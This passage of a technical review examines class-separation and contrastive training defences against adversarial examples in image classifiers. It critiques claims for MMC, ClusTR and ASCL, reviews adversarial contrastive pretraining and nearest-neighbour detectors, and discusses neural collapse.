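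Pang and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack called SPSA, which estimates the gradient by testing many small random changes. As they gave it more samples per step, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%, close to the 36.0% under ten-step PGD. They took this agreement as evidence against gradient masking. In hindsight, both attacks missed most of the errors. Croce and Hein's random search stopped at a similar 35.82% on the deeper network, even though that network has no robustness at this limit.

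With adversarial training, the MMC network still scores 43.48%, so it is partly robust, but that claim was 11.5 points too high. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 without any centre loss scored 43.21% in the same evaluation, and Mądry and colleagues' larger network scored 44.04%. Croce and Hein didn't test a 32-layer network with adversarial training alone, so we can't tell from their results exactly how much MMC adds. But adversarial training could plausibly explain all of the remaining robustness.

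Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences they attacked. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and one did not reply to the first message. The paper doesn't name that team, so it's unclear whether Pang and colleagues were among the twelve.

### ClusTR and its guarantee

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness*, allow each class several centres. Their method, ClusTR, first trains a network with cross-entropy, then removes the last layer and continues training with an existing loss called the Magnet loss. After each pass through the data, the k-means algorithm finds two clusters in each class's features and takes their averages as the new centres. For an image with features $f$, the loss is

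$$\max\Big(0,\; \alpha + \frac{\|f - \mu_y\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sum_{\mu \,\in\, \text{wrong}} e^{-\|f - \mu\|^2/2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $\mu_y$ is the nearest centre of the right class, the sum covers the centres of all other classes, and $\sigma^2$ is roughly the average squared distance between images and their own centres. The loss resembles the soft nearest-neighbour loss, with centres in place of neighbours and a temperature of $2\sigma^2$. Scaling up the features doesn't lower the loss, because $\sigma^2$ grows with them.

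The decision rule uses the same weights. Each centre gets the weight $e^{-\|f-\mu\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the class whose centres have the largest total weight wins.

The theoretical argument starts with two classes and one centre each. Suppose $f(x)$ is closer to $\mu_1$ than to $\mu_2$. If an attacker moves the features by $v$, the difference between the two squared distances changes by $2\,v \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_2)$. A pixel change $\delta$ can move the features by at most $L\|\delta\|$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, so the difference shrinks by at most $2L\|\delta\|\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|$. The label therefore can't change as long as

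$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\|f(x) - \mu_2\|^2 - \|f(x) - \mu_1\|^2}{2L\,\|\mu_2 - \mu_1\|}$$

This is the distance from the features to the plane halfway between the centres, divided by $L$. With centres at 0 and 10 and features at 2, the plane is at 5, and the formula gives (64 − 4)/(20$L$) = 3/$L$. Like the distance that ARML increases, this guarantee is never smaller than the simple bound $m/(2L)$.

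Alfarra and colleagues extend the result to more classes by considering only the two centres closest to the image. This doesn't work in general. Suppose the features are at 0, the right centre is at 1, and two wrong centres are at 2 and −2.1. The wrong centre at 2 is closer to the features, and its boundary with the right centre is at 1.5. But the boundary between the right centre and the one at −2.1 is at −0.55, so the guarantee is 0.55/$L$, not 1.5/$L$. A correct version would take the smallest value over all the wrong centres.

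The other assumptions also limit what the theorem can support:

- It applies to a nearest-centre rule, while ClusTR adds up weights over several centres.
- It covers $\ell_2$ changes, while the experiments use an $\ell_\infty$ limit.
- It guarantees only that the label stays the same, and the label might be wrong to begin with.
- It needs a Lipschitz constant, which Alfarra and colleagues estimated only for small networks on synthetic data.

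The last point matters most because the Magnet loss is meant to increase the numerator of the guarantee but doesn't limit the network's sensitivity. The prototype conformity loss doesn't limit it either.

### ClusTR's results

Alfarra and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks and attacked them with up to 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, from ten random starts. They also combined ClusTR with QTRADES, their name for a quick version of TRADES that creates each adversarial example in a single step.

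| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial examples in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adversarial training, a cheaper variant | yes | 85.96% | 46.19% |
| Magnet loss from the start | no | 83.14% | 22.54% |
| ClusTR | no | 87.34% | 47.76% |
| QTRADES | one-step | 81.07% | 43.42% |
| ClusTR with QTRADES | one-step | 91.03% | 74.04% |

On SVHN, ClusTR with QTRADES kept 84.75% accuracy. These results would be remarkable if they held. ClusTR alone appears to match adversarial training without adversarial examples, and one attack step per image raises its accuracy by 26 points.

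Alfarra and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that maximises the Magnet loss, which lowered accuracy to 66.52% on CIFAR-10 and 78.79% on SVHN. They call the drop rather marginal. But the Magnet loss is a poor target for an attack because the loss and its gradient are both zero once an image meets the margin $\alpha$, which they set to 12.5 on CIFAR-10. Unless the attack left out the cut-off at zero, it would have had no gradient to follow from many starting points. The attack that defeated MMC, which pulls the features towards each wrong centre in turn, would be a much better test.

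The results at other limits are also suspicious, because accuracy falls so little as the limit grows, which is a symptom of gradient masking. On SVHN, the accuracy of ClusTR with QTRADES drops only from 87.5% at 2/255 to 80.0% at 16/255, and it is still 71.5% at 25.5/255.

Neither Croce and Hein nor Tramèr and colleagues included ClusTR in their retests, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere below the reported figures. Alfarra and colleagues explicitly decline to claim robustness beyond PGD and accept that other attacks may succeed.

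They also checked whether a defender could skip the special training. Putting k-means centres on the features of an ordinary network reduced its clean accuracy from 95.0% to 21.6%, so they conclude that training has to enforce the clusters. Such a large drop is puzzling, because Sitawarin and Wagner's kNN classifier was as accurate as the ordinary CIFAR-10 network whose features it used. The drop may be due more to how k-means placed the centres than to the features.

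### Where robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stands

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack. According to its Hugging Face description, it covers more than 120 models and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to overestimate robustness. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* reproduces three of its CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, all for wide residual networks with 70 layers. Two 2023 networks, by Peng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, reach 71.1% and 70.7%, and a 2021 network by Gowal and colleagues reaches 66.1%. The best figure on the leaderboard may be higher than 71.1%, because CodeSOTA's list is incomplete. In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the best was 59.53%.

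This makes ClusTR's 74.04% hard to believe, since it comes from a much smaller network trained on one-step adversarial examples. Even the 66.52% under the adaptive attack would slightly exceed Gowal and colleagues' result.

Class-separation losses don't seem to have driven the progress. *Initial Query*, a page on security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, includes part of an undated copy of the leaderboard, in which the network that led in 2020 is 32nd. The papers listed around it improve adversarial training by using unlabelled or generated images, changing the weights during training, or emphasising some examples more than others, and none of their titles mentions separating the classes. Gowal and colleagues' network also relied on generated images. CodeSOTA doesn't describe how the top two networks were trained, so either may have used a separation loss.

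Croce and Hein's comparison gives firmer evidence for 2020. Among the CIFAR-10 defences it covers that explicitly pull the classes apart, TLA did best, but it was 12 points behind the overall leader, an adversarially trained network that also learned from extra unlabelled images.

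## Supervised contrastive training with and without adversarial examples

The supervised contrastive loss pulls the features of every pair of same-class images together, so each class forms a cluster without needing a defined centre. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2024) hypothesises that features aligned in this way become inherently resistant to adversarial changes. The evidence for this depends heavily on whether the changes are random or deliberate.

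### Random corruptions

Khosla and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C, a copy of the ImageNet test images with added noise, blur, compression and similar damage. They measured the mean corruption error, which is scaled so that AlexNet, an early network, scores 100. Replacing cross-entropy with the supervised contrastive loss lowered this error from 68.6 to 67.2 for a ResNet-50 and from 52.4 to 50.6 for a ResNet-200. A version of the measure that allows for differences in clean accuracy also fell, by 1.6 and 2.6 points. These improvements are modest, and moving from the ResNet-50 to the ResNet-200 lowered the mean corruption error about ten times as much as changing the loss did.

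*A Broad Study on the Transferability of Visual Representations with Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports larger gains on two image sets from adding a label-free contrastive loss to cross-entropy. Accuracy rose by 5.18 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, and by 4.38 points on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

None of these tests used the network's gradients to choose the images. Like random noise, corruptions rarely change an image in the most damaging direction, so good results on them are weak evidence of robustness to attacks.

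### Deliberate attacks on ordinary contrastive networks

*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) compares three ways of training a ResNet-50 without adversarial examples: cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive loss, and a contrastive loss that doesn't use labels. The label-free loss treats two randomly altered copies of an image as a positive pair and every other image as a negative, even if it belongs to the same class. The figures are averages over five training runs.

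| Attack | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, supervised contrastive | CIFAR-10, label-free | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, supervised contrastive | CIFAR-100, label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 95.5% | 92.7% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 68.9% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 29.6% | 38.8% | 26.8% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 9.4% |
| PGD, $\ell_2$ limit of 0.25 | 15.7% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 11.5% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
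| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 18.6% | 24.3% | 13.7% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 8.7% |

The supervised contrastive loss beat cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 under all six attack settings that Gupta and colleagues tried, but it did worse on CIFAR-100 under five of the six, so it has no consistent advantage. Even the CIFAR-10 results are poor, with only 24.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation limit of 1/255, an eighth of the usual one. Any change within that limit is also within 8/255, so accuracy against the strongest possible attack at 8/255 can't be higher than 24.3%. Accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 was 38.8% only because this one-step attack misses many of the changes that cause errors.

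In *Understanding and Achieving Efficient Robustness with Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-18 trained with the original supervised contrastive loss. It classified 93.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Five steps of PGD at the usual limit of 8/255 reduced this to 1.2%, and both 250-step PGD and AutoAttack reduced it to 0.0%. This rules out any strong version of the hypothesis that aligned features are inherently resistant to adversarial examples.

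Gupta and colleagues attribute the weakness of the label-free loss to false negatives, which are images of the same class that the loss pushes apart. With ten equally common classes, about one negative in ten is false. Pushing these images apart spreads out each class and brings the edges of different classes closer together. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.19 times the average distance within a class for label-free training, compared with 1.98 times for supervised training. Detecting and removing false negatives during training closed up to 68% of the robustness gap between the two.

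That last experiment is good evidence that false negatives do harm. The claim that weaker separation leads to weaker robustness is less secure. Gupta and colleagues argue for it mainly by intuition, and the distance ratio doesn't measure how far a pixel change moves the features. Sitawarin and Wagner's soft-loss network on MNIST, for example, had tighter classes than its cross-entropy counterpart but was easier to fool.

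Results for the label-free loss also show that robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks can differ greatly. *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022) found that networks trained without labels generally lost less accuracy than supervised ones on images with corrupted pixels or patches. Gupta and colleagues report the opposite for corruptions, so it is unsettled which networks handle them better. Under the attacks Gupta and colleagues used, the label-free contrastive networks did worse on both CIFAR sets.

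All these attacks target the class scores. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, also attacked the features. Their attacker knows the encoder (the network that produces the features) and maximises the contrastive loss it was trained with, without using the linear classifier on top. On CIFAR-10, 40 steps of PGD at 4/255 left the supervised contrastive network with 30.3% accuracy and the label-free one with 19.6%. At 16/255, their accuracies were 10.1% and 7.2%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

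This attack is closer to an attack on a neighbour search than the others are, because raising the contrastive loss moves an image away from its own class and towards other images. But the accuracy is still that of a linear classifier, and the attack doesn't use that classifier's decision boundaries, so 30.3% is an upper bound on its accuracy under attack.

### Adversarial examples as anchors, positives and negatives

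Bui and colleagues combined the supervised contrastive loss with adversarial training. Their method, Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning (ASCL), creates an adversarial copy $i'$ of every image $i$ in the batch with ten steps of PGD. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\frac{1}{|P_i|+1}\sum_{j \,\in\, P_i \cup \{i'\}} \log \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \,\in\, P_i \cup N_i \cup \{i'\}} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

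Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between two images' features and $\tau$ is 0.07. $P_i$ contains the other images of the same class and their adversarial copies, and $N_i$ contains the images of other classes and their adversarial copies. Training adds the same loss with $i$ and $i'$ exchanged, which makes the adversarial copy the anchor. Each adversarial example is therefore used as an anchor, a positive for its own class and a negative for the others. In the triplet method TLA, by contrast, only the anchor is adversarial.

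ASCL applies the loss directly to the penultimate layer, so it shapes the features that a neighbour search would use. Bui and colleagues also tried applying it after a small extra network, as Khosla and colleagues do. A single linear layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.0% to 42.3%, but two layers lowered it to 41.1%. Their explanation for the drop is that points close together after a non-linear network need not be close together before it.

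The full objective has two other parts, ordinary adversarial training and a consistency penalty that matters a good deal. Similar to the one in TRADES, this penalty discourages the model from giving an image and its adversarial copy different class probabilities.

### Which positives and negatives to keep

A batch of 128 images and their adversarial copies has 256 feature vectors. With ten classes, each anchor has on average 26.4 positives and 228.6 negatives. Bui and colleagues argue that most of the negatives are useless, since pushing a dog away from a shark teaches the network little if it never confuses the two. They tried three ways of choosing among them, based on the labels that the network currently predicts:

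- Hard selection keeps only the negatives that the network assigns to the anchor's true class.
- Soft selection keeps the negatives that the network assigns to the same class as the anchor, whether or not that class is right.
- Leaked selection chooses negatives like soft selection, and also drops any positive that the network assigns to a different class from the anchor. The anchor's own adversarial copy always stays.

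Suppose the network misclassifies an image of a dog as a cat. Hard selection pushes the image away from non-dogs that the network classifies as dogs. Soft selection pushes it away from correctly classified cats, which seems more useful for correcting this mistake. Leaked selection does the same, but pulls the image only towards other dogs misclassified as cats. By the end of training, leaked selection used 11.3 positives and 14.3 negatives per anchor.

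| Selection (ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| Hard | 75.5% | 53.1% | 41.3% |
| Soft | 75.5% | 53.4% | 40.4% |
| Leaked | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

The ranking is uncertain, because the AutoAttack figures for this network come from 1,000 test images and each has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Comparing methods on the same images reduces the error in the difference, but retraining can also change results by a point. Still, the table shows that discarding 94% of the negatives does not visibly reduce robustness.

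### Comparing the spread within and between classes

Bui and colleagues motivate the loss with a ratio they call the relative intra-class divergence. It is the average cosine distance from an anchor to images of its own class, divided by the average distance to images of other classes, with adversarial copies included in both groups. They noticed that adversarial training shrinks distances within classes but also brings different classes closer together. The contrastive term is meant to keep distances within classes small while moving different classes apart.

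| Training (ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Ratio | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 48.1% |
| ADR, an earlier method by the same group | 0.63 | 51.5% |
| ASCL, all images | 0.49 | 52.7% |
| ASCL, leaked selection | 0.48 | 53.7% |

A lower ratio goes with higher robust accuracy, as the paper claims, but larger drops in the ratio don't correspond to larger gains in accuracy. Between adversarial training and ADR, the ratio falls by only 0.01 while accuracy rises by 3.4 points. Between ADR and ASCL, the ratio falls by 0.14 and accuracy rises by 1.2 points. Four networks are too few to establish how the ratio and robustness are related, and the contrastive loss is designed to lower a quantity very similar to this ratio.

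Averages are also the wrong thing to measure for a neighbour vote. Suppose an anchor is at a distance of 0.2 from every member of its own class and 0.4 from each of two images of other classes. The ratio of average distances is 0.5. If those two images move to distances of 0.05 and 0.75, the ratio is still 0.5, but the anchor's nearest neighbour now belongs to the wrong class.

### What the contrastive term adds to adversarial training

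In the main comparison on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 trained using ASCL with leaked selection had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 36.1% for adversarial training. Bui and colleagues also tested each part of ASCL separately, which shows where the 5.9-point difference comes from.

| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 78.8% | 48.1% | 36.1% |
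| With the contrastive term | 80.1% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| With the consistency penalty, weight 2 | 75.4% | 53.0% | 40.0% |
| With the consistency penalty, weight 3 | 73.3% | 54.4% | 42.3% |
| With the contrastive term and the penalty, weight 2 | 76.4% | 52.7% | 40.9% |
| The same with leaked selection | 75.5% | 53.7% | 42.0% |

The consistency penalty alone provides 3.9 of the 5.9 points. Adding the contrastive term provides another 0.9, and leaked selection another 1.1. Without the penalty, the contrastive term makes the network less robust, and giving the term two to four times the weight doesn't help. A defender could reach about the same robustness by raising the penalty's weight to 3, but would lose 2.2 points of clean accuracy. So the main benefit of the contrastive term on this network is higher clean accuracy.

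The results are more favourable on larger networks, where AutoAttack ran on the full test set:

| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | Wide ResNet, clean | Wide ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 82.75% | 48.81% | 84.93% | 51.12% |
| With the contrastive term | 85.02% | 50.31% | 87.70% | 52.80% |
| With the consistency penalty | 83.73% | 49.39% | 85.96% | 51.87% |
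| With both | 84.54% | 49.66% | 87.12% | 52.53% |

Here the contrastive term alone adds 1.5 and 1.7 points under AutoAttack. It also raises clean accuracy, which is unusual for a change that improves robustness. It is hard to tell why the effect has the opposite sign on the ResNet-20, because that network was trained with a different optimiser and its adversarial training, unlike that of the larger networks, also included cross-entropy on clean images.

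On the Wide ResNet, the contrastive term lowered accuracy under PGD from 55.04% to 54.05% but raised it under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures are more reliable because that attack finds more errors on both networks. ASCL was competitive with other published methods of the time. TRADES had slightly higher robust accuracy on a Wide ResNet (53.08%) but lower clean accuracy (84.92%).

On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-20 trained with ASCL had 31.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 25.7% for adversarial training. Perturbations were limited to 0.01 per pixel, less than a third of the usual 8/255. ASCL's result also includes the effect of the consistency penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 6.2-point gain comes from the contrastive term.

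*Adversarial Supervised Contrastive Learning* describes a different method with the same abbreviation as Bui and colleagues' method. It uses supervised contrastive training to prepare an encoder for later tasks, whereas Bui and colleagues train the encoder and the classifier together.

### Adversarial contrastive training without labels

In *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) showed that the attack used in training doesn't need class labels either. Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), makes two randomly altered copies of each image. PGD then changes one copy to maximise the contrastive loss, which moves its features away from those of the other copy and towards those of different images. RoCL uses the changed copy as an additional positive in training.

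Like the soft nearest-neighbour loss, RoCL's loss adds up the positives before taking the logarithm, so one close positive can make the loss small even if another is distant. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, the anchor has a cosine of 0.9 with the other copy and 0.3 with the adversarial one, and ten other images have cosines of 0. The loss is only 0.001, so training would hardly pull the adversarial copy closer. Kim and colleagues add a separate term with the adversarial copy as the anchor. If that copy also has a cosine of 0.3 with the other copy and 0 with the ten images, this term is 0.40, which training can still reduce.

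This attack is attractive for a neighbour-based defence because it moves an image's features relative to those of other images, instead of pushing class scores across a boundary. It resembles the attack in ASK, except that ASK uses labels to decide which neighbours are wrong. But Kim and colleagues measured robustness with a linear classifier on the features, so the benefit for a neighbour vote is still a conjecture.

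*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced a similar method, ACL, partly because robust training needs more data than ordinary training and unlabelled images are easy to obtain. RoCL and ACL are usually followed by fine-tuning, which trains the encoder and a new classifier on labelled images. Bui and colleagues list published results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after supervised adversarial fine-tuning, with accuracy under PGD of 43.85% for RoCL and 52.82% for ACL. Their own ResNet-18 reached 52.95% with adversarial training alone. The attacks may differ between papers, but these results give no evidence that label-free pretraining improves the final robustness when labels are plentiful.

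*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) asks whether a robust encoder stays robust after light fine-tuning, which is much cheaper than adversarial training of the whole network. Ghofrani and colleagues tested this with three recipes, all starting from an encoder that had gone through adversarial contrastive training:

- freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on clean images;
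- freeze the encoder and train the linear classifier on adversarial images as well;
- train the encoder and the classifier together on clean and adversarial images.

For the label-free encoder, retraining the whole network gave by far the best results, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the retrained network outperformed those that had used labels from the start. For the supervised contrastive encoder, all the recipes gave nearly the same results. Ghofrani and colleagues conclude that the label-free encoder had lacked label information, which full retraining supplied. They also found that adversarially training only the encoder did not reliably make the classifier on top robust.

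However, an earlier comparison found that adversarial pretraining contributed more than adversarial fine-tuning, according to *Adversarial Contrastive Learning by Permuting Cluster Assignments* (2022). That comparison probably used older label-free tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from an image, so the result may depend on the pretraining task.

Ghofrani and colleagues also compared the networks' features using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same set of images. In ordinary networks, the features of clean and adversarial images differed strongly, especially near the output. After adversarial training they were very similar, regardless of the loss. The three kinds of network also became more similar to one another, which suggests that the choice between a contrastive loss and cross-entropy matters less with adversarial training. This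 is consistent with the small gains from the contrastive term in ASCL. But centred kernel alignment compares whole sets of images, so the similarity score could stay high even if an attack gave some images the wrong neighbours.

*Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data* (2025) extends the approach to partly labelled data.

### Neighbour votes on contrastive features

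There seems to be no published experiment that attacks the kNN vote on features from supervised contrastive training, whether or not the training included adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues mention earlier work in which label-free adversarial training made a kNN classifier more robust, but they don't say which attack was used.

The closest available test is Panum and colleagues' attack on feature distances. Networks trained with the older pairwise contrastive loss resisted it much better after adversarial training. The supervised contrastive loss may well behave similarly, since it doesn't penalise sensitivity to pixel changes either.

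ASCL would be a natural candidate for such a test because it shapes the penultimate layer directly and includes adversarial copies in every comparison. But Bui and colleagues attacked only the class scores, in both training and testing.

### Detecting unusual inputs and detecting attackers

Neighbour distances can also flag images that belong to none of the training classes. In 2022, Sun and colleagues proposed a detector that measures the distance from an image's features to its k-th nearest training example and rejects the image if the distance is too large. For example, if clean images usually have their fifth neighbour within 0.3, the detector would reject a photograph of an unfamiliar object whose fifth neighbour is 0.8 away.

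Success at detecting unfamiliar objects is little evidence that the detector will catch attacks, because an attacker can choose where an image lands in feature space rather than leaving it to the network. For example, an adversarial picture of a truck might have features within 0.2 of those of five birds. The detector would then accept the picture, and the vote would classify it as a bird.

Bui and colleagues' t-SNE plots suggest that this problem is common in ordinary networks, where adversarial CIFAR-10 images lay well inside the wrong classes and were misclassified with high confidence. After training with ASCL, they lay at the edges of the clusters and the network's confidence was lower. If the plots reflect the real distances, that would make them easier to detect. However, the attack only had to make the class scores wrong, and an attacker who knew about the detector could keep moving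 the features further into the wrong cluster.

Recent detectors often use vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. The best-known is CLIP, whose contrastive training pulls an image's features towards those of its caption. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) proposes a detector called A⁴D that compares an image's CLIP features with those of a fixed set of text prompts. A⁴D needs no attack examples and no access to the classifier it protects. It relies on the observation that CLIP's features shift noticeably under adversarial changes that people can hardly see.

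This detector relies on small pixel changes moving the features, whereas a neighbour-based defence usually tries to limit that movement to make the vote safer. Both aims can be met if separate networks handle classification and detection. But similarity to a prompt varies smoothly with the pixels, so an attacker with access to CLIP could fool the classifier while keeping the similarities close to those of the clean image. Detecting attacks aimed only at the classifier would not show that the detector can withstand this one.

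Neighbours play a smaller part in this line of work. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists among its predecessors GeoDetect, a geometric detector for vision-language models, and a 2020 method that combines nearest neighbours with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. The 2020 method relies on the idea that a normal image's nearest neighbours tend to be the examples that supported its label, while an adversarial image's often are not. To pass this check, an attacker has to match both the neighbours and the influences, which is harder than moving the features alone but may still be possible.

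## Whether robust networks mix or separate the classes

The losses discussed so far impose some arrangement on the classes, and researchers then test whether the network has become robust. Researchers can also take robust and non-robust networks that were not trained to arrange the classes, and measure how mixed or separated the classes are. Frosst and colleagues did this to support their case for mixing, while later work on neural collapse seems to favour separation. Much of the disagreement depends on which layer researchers measure, and how.

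### Entanglement during ordinary training

Frosst and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy alone and tracked the soft nearest-neighbour loss of each layer in its last block. The loss first fell sharply in every layer, then rose in all except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. Frosst and colleagues suggest that the lower layers learn features that several classes share, such as the wheels on cars and trucks, while the output layer has to make the classes easy for a linear classifier to tell apart.

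The loss averaged over each block stayed level or rose in the first three blocks and fell steadily in the last. This fits the single-layer results only if the loss at the last block's output layer fell by more than it rose at the block's other layers. Either way, the classes stayed mixed through most of the network and separated near the end.

On MNIST, by contrast, the loss fell throughout training in every layer of a network with one convolutional and three fully connected layers. Frosst and colleagues attribute this to MNIST being easier to separate from the pixels alone. This is plausible, since a neighbour vote on the raw pixels is already about 95% accurate.

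Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) also found no rise on CIFAR-10 in *Topological Neural Collapse*. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers and measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them. Once training was under way, this ratio kept shrinking in every layer. Their architecture, training loss and measure all differ from those of Frosst and colleagues, so it is hard to say which explains the different result. The measure could matter because it compares images with their class average, so a class that forms several tight clusters counts as spread out even though its soft nearest-neighbour loss can be close to zero.

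### A plain and a robust MNIST network

To check whether mixing conflicts with robustness, Frosst and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples and compared it with an ordinary network of the same architecture. Neither network was trained with a mixing bonus. Each percentage in the table is a loss converted into the geometric mean chance of drawing a neighbour from the right class.

| Layer | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
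|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 1.39 (25%) | 2.21 (11%) |
| Second convolutional | 0.75 (47%) | 1.97 (14%) |
| Fully connected | 1.75 (17%) | 0.46 (63%) |
| Class scores | 0.13 (88%) | 0.21 (81%) |

They take the two convolutional layers as evidence that mixing helps in the worst case. They don't discuss the fully connected layer, where the robust network separates the classes far better than the ordinary one. The difference in the class scores is too small to interpret, because they measured the loss on only 128 test images, and two images with a loss term of 5 each would be enough to produce it.

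The convolutional results have a problem too. The chance level for such a batch is about 2.3, so a first-layer loss of 2.21 would mean that neighbours there are almost random. This is hard to believe, since Sitawarin and Wagner's nearest-neighbour vote on the third convolutional layer of an adversarially trained MNIST network was 97% accurate.

The temperature probably explains this, because Frosst and colleagues fixed it at 100 for this table instead of minimising the loss over it. If the squared distances between features are well below 100, every example gets nearly the same weight, and the loss is close to its chance level even if every nearest neighbour has the right class. Shrinking well-separated features can therefore raise the loss without changing any nearest neighbours, as in the earlier four-point example.

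Adversarial training may well shrink the features in this way. In Sitawarin and Wagner's experiments, it lowered the Jacobian norm from 26.2 to 9.45. If the distances between images shrank by the same factor, the loss would change as if the temperature had risen nearly eightfold. The ordinary network's values also look odd, because they would mean that its classes separate, mix and separate again from one layer to the next. It is more probable that the features in its fully connected layer are small.

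### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens to the last layer before the class scores when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image collections, and found four tendencies:

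- The features of each class shrink towards the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with the angles as wide as possible.
- The weights of the final linear classifier line up with these averages.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

Pang and colleagues imposed this arrangement in advance with their Max-Mahalanobis centres, but ordinary training evidently approaches it on its own.

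The usual measure of the first tendency is

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes the spread of features within classes, and $\Sigma_B$ describes the spread of the class averages. The symbol $\dagger$ marks a kind of matrix inverse, so the formula amounts to dividing one spread by the other. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies both spreads by a hundred and leaves NC1 unchanged, so NC1 doesn't have the problem that a fixed temperature causes.

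In a fully collapsed layer, the classes are as separate as they can be. All training images in a class have the same features, the soft nearest-neighbour loss is zero when minimised over temperature, and the feature margin is the full distance between two class averages. If wide feature margins were enough for robustness, collapsed networks should be very hard to fool.

Papyan and colleagues claim that collapse improves robustness. They attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and divided the length of each change by the length of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch (pass through the training data) with no training errors and the last epoch. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few networks account for most of the improvement. The comparison also doesn't separate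 the effect of collapse from the effects of other changes late in training.

Collapse removes most of the variation within a class, but the variation that remains still has some structure. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split each class in half at random and compared the correlations between a layer's units in the two halves. In the last hidden layer on CIFAR-10, NC1 fell from 21.3 to 0.034 over training, yet the difference between the halves' correlations grew about sixtyfold. This doesn't contradict collapse, because correlations don't depend on the size of the variation. Part of the growth came from units that had stopped responding to some classes, but most of it remained after correcting for them.

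### What an attack does to collapsed classes

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks for 400 epochs, long enough for the features to collapse, and then altered the training images. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel hardly changed the arrangement of the features, but after PGD with a limit of 8/255, the features of each true class no longer gathered around a point and the class averages were no longer evenly spaced.

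Su and colleagues then grouped the same images by the class that the network predicted. On average, the features of images misclassified as birds pointed in nearly the same direction as those of real birds, but differed in length. They call this "cluster leaping". The attack only lowers the probability of the true class, so it could have left the features between classes instead. They also ran attacks that pushed the images in each class towards the next class in the list. All of these attacks succeeded, and the new class averages were again evenly spaced in angle but unequal in length.

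This is a problem for a neighbour search on the last hidden layer, since many of an altered image's neighbours would share the same wrong class. A detector could still identify altered images by the wrong length of their feature vectors if clean images all sat exactly on their class averages, but collapse mostly describes training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran report in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) that collapse does not hold for CIFAR-10 test images, and that in several settings more collapse in training was associated with worse test performance. A detector therefore has to accept clean images that are some distance from their class average, so it could accept some altered images too.

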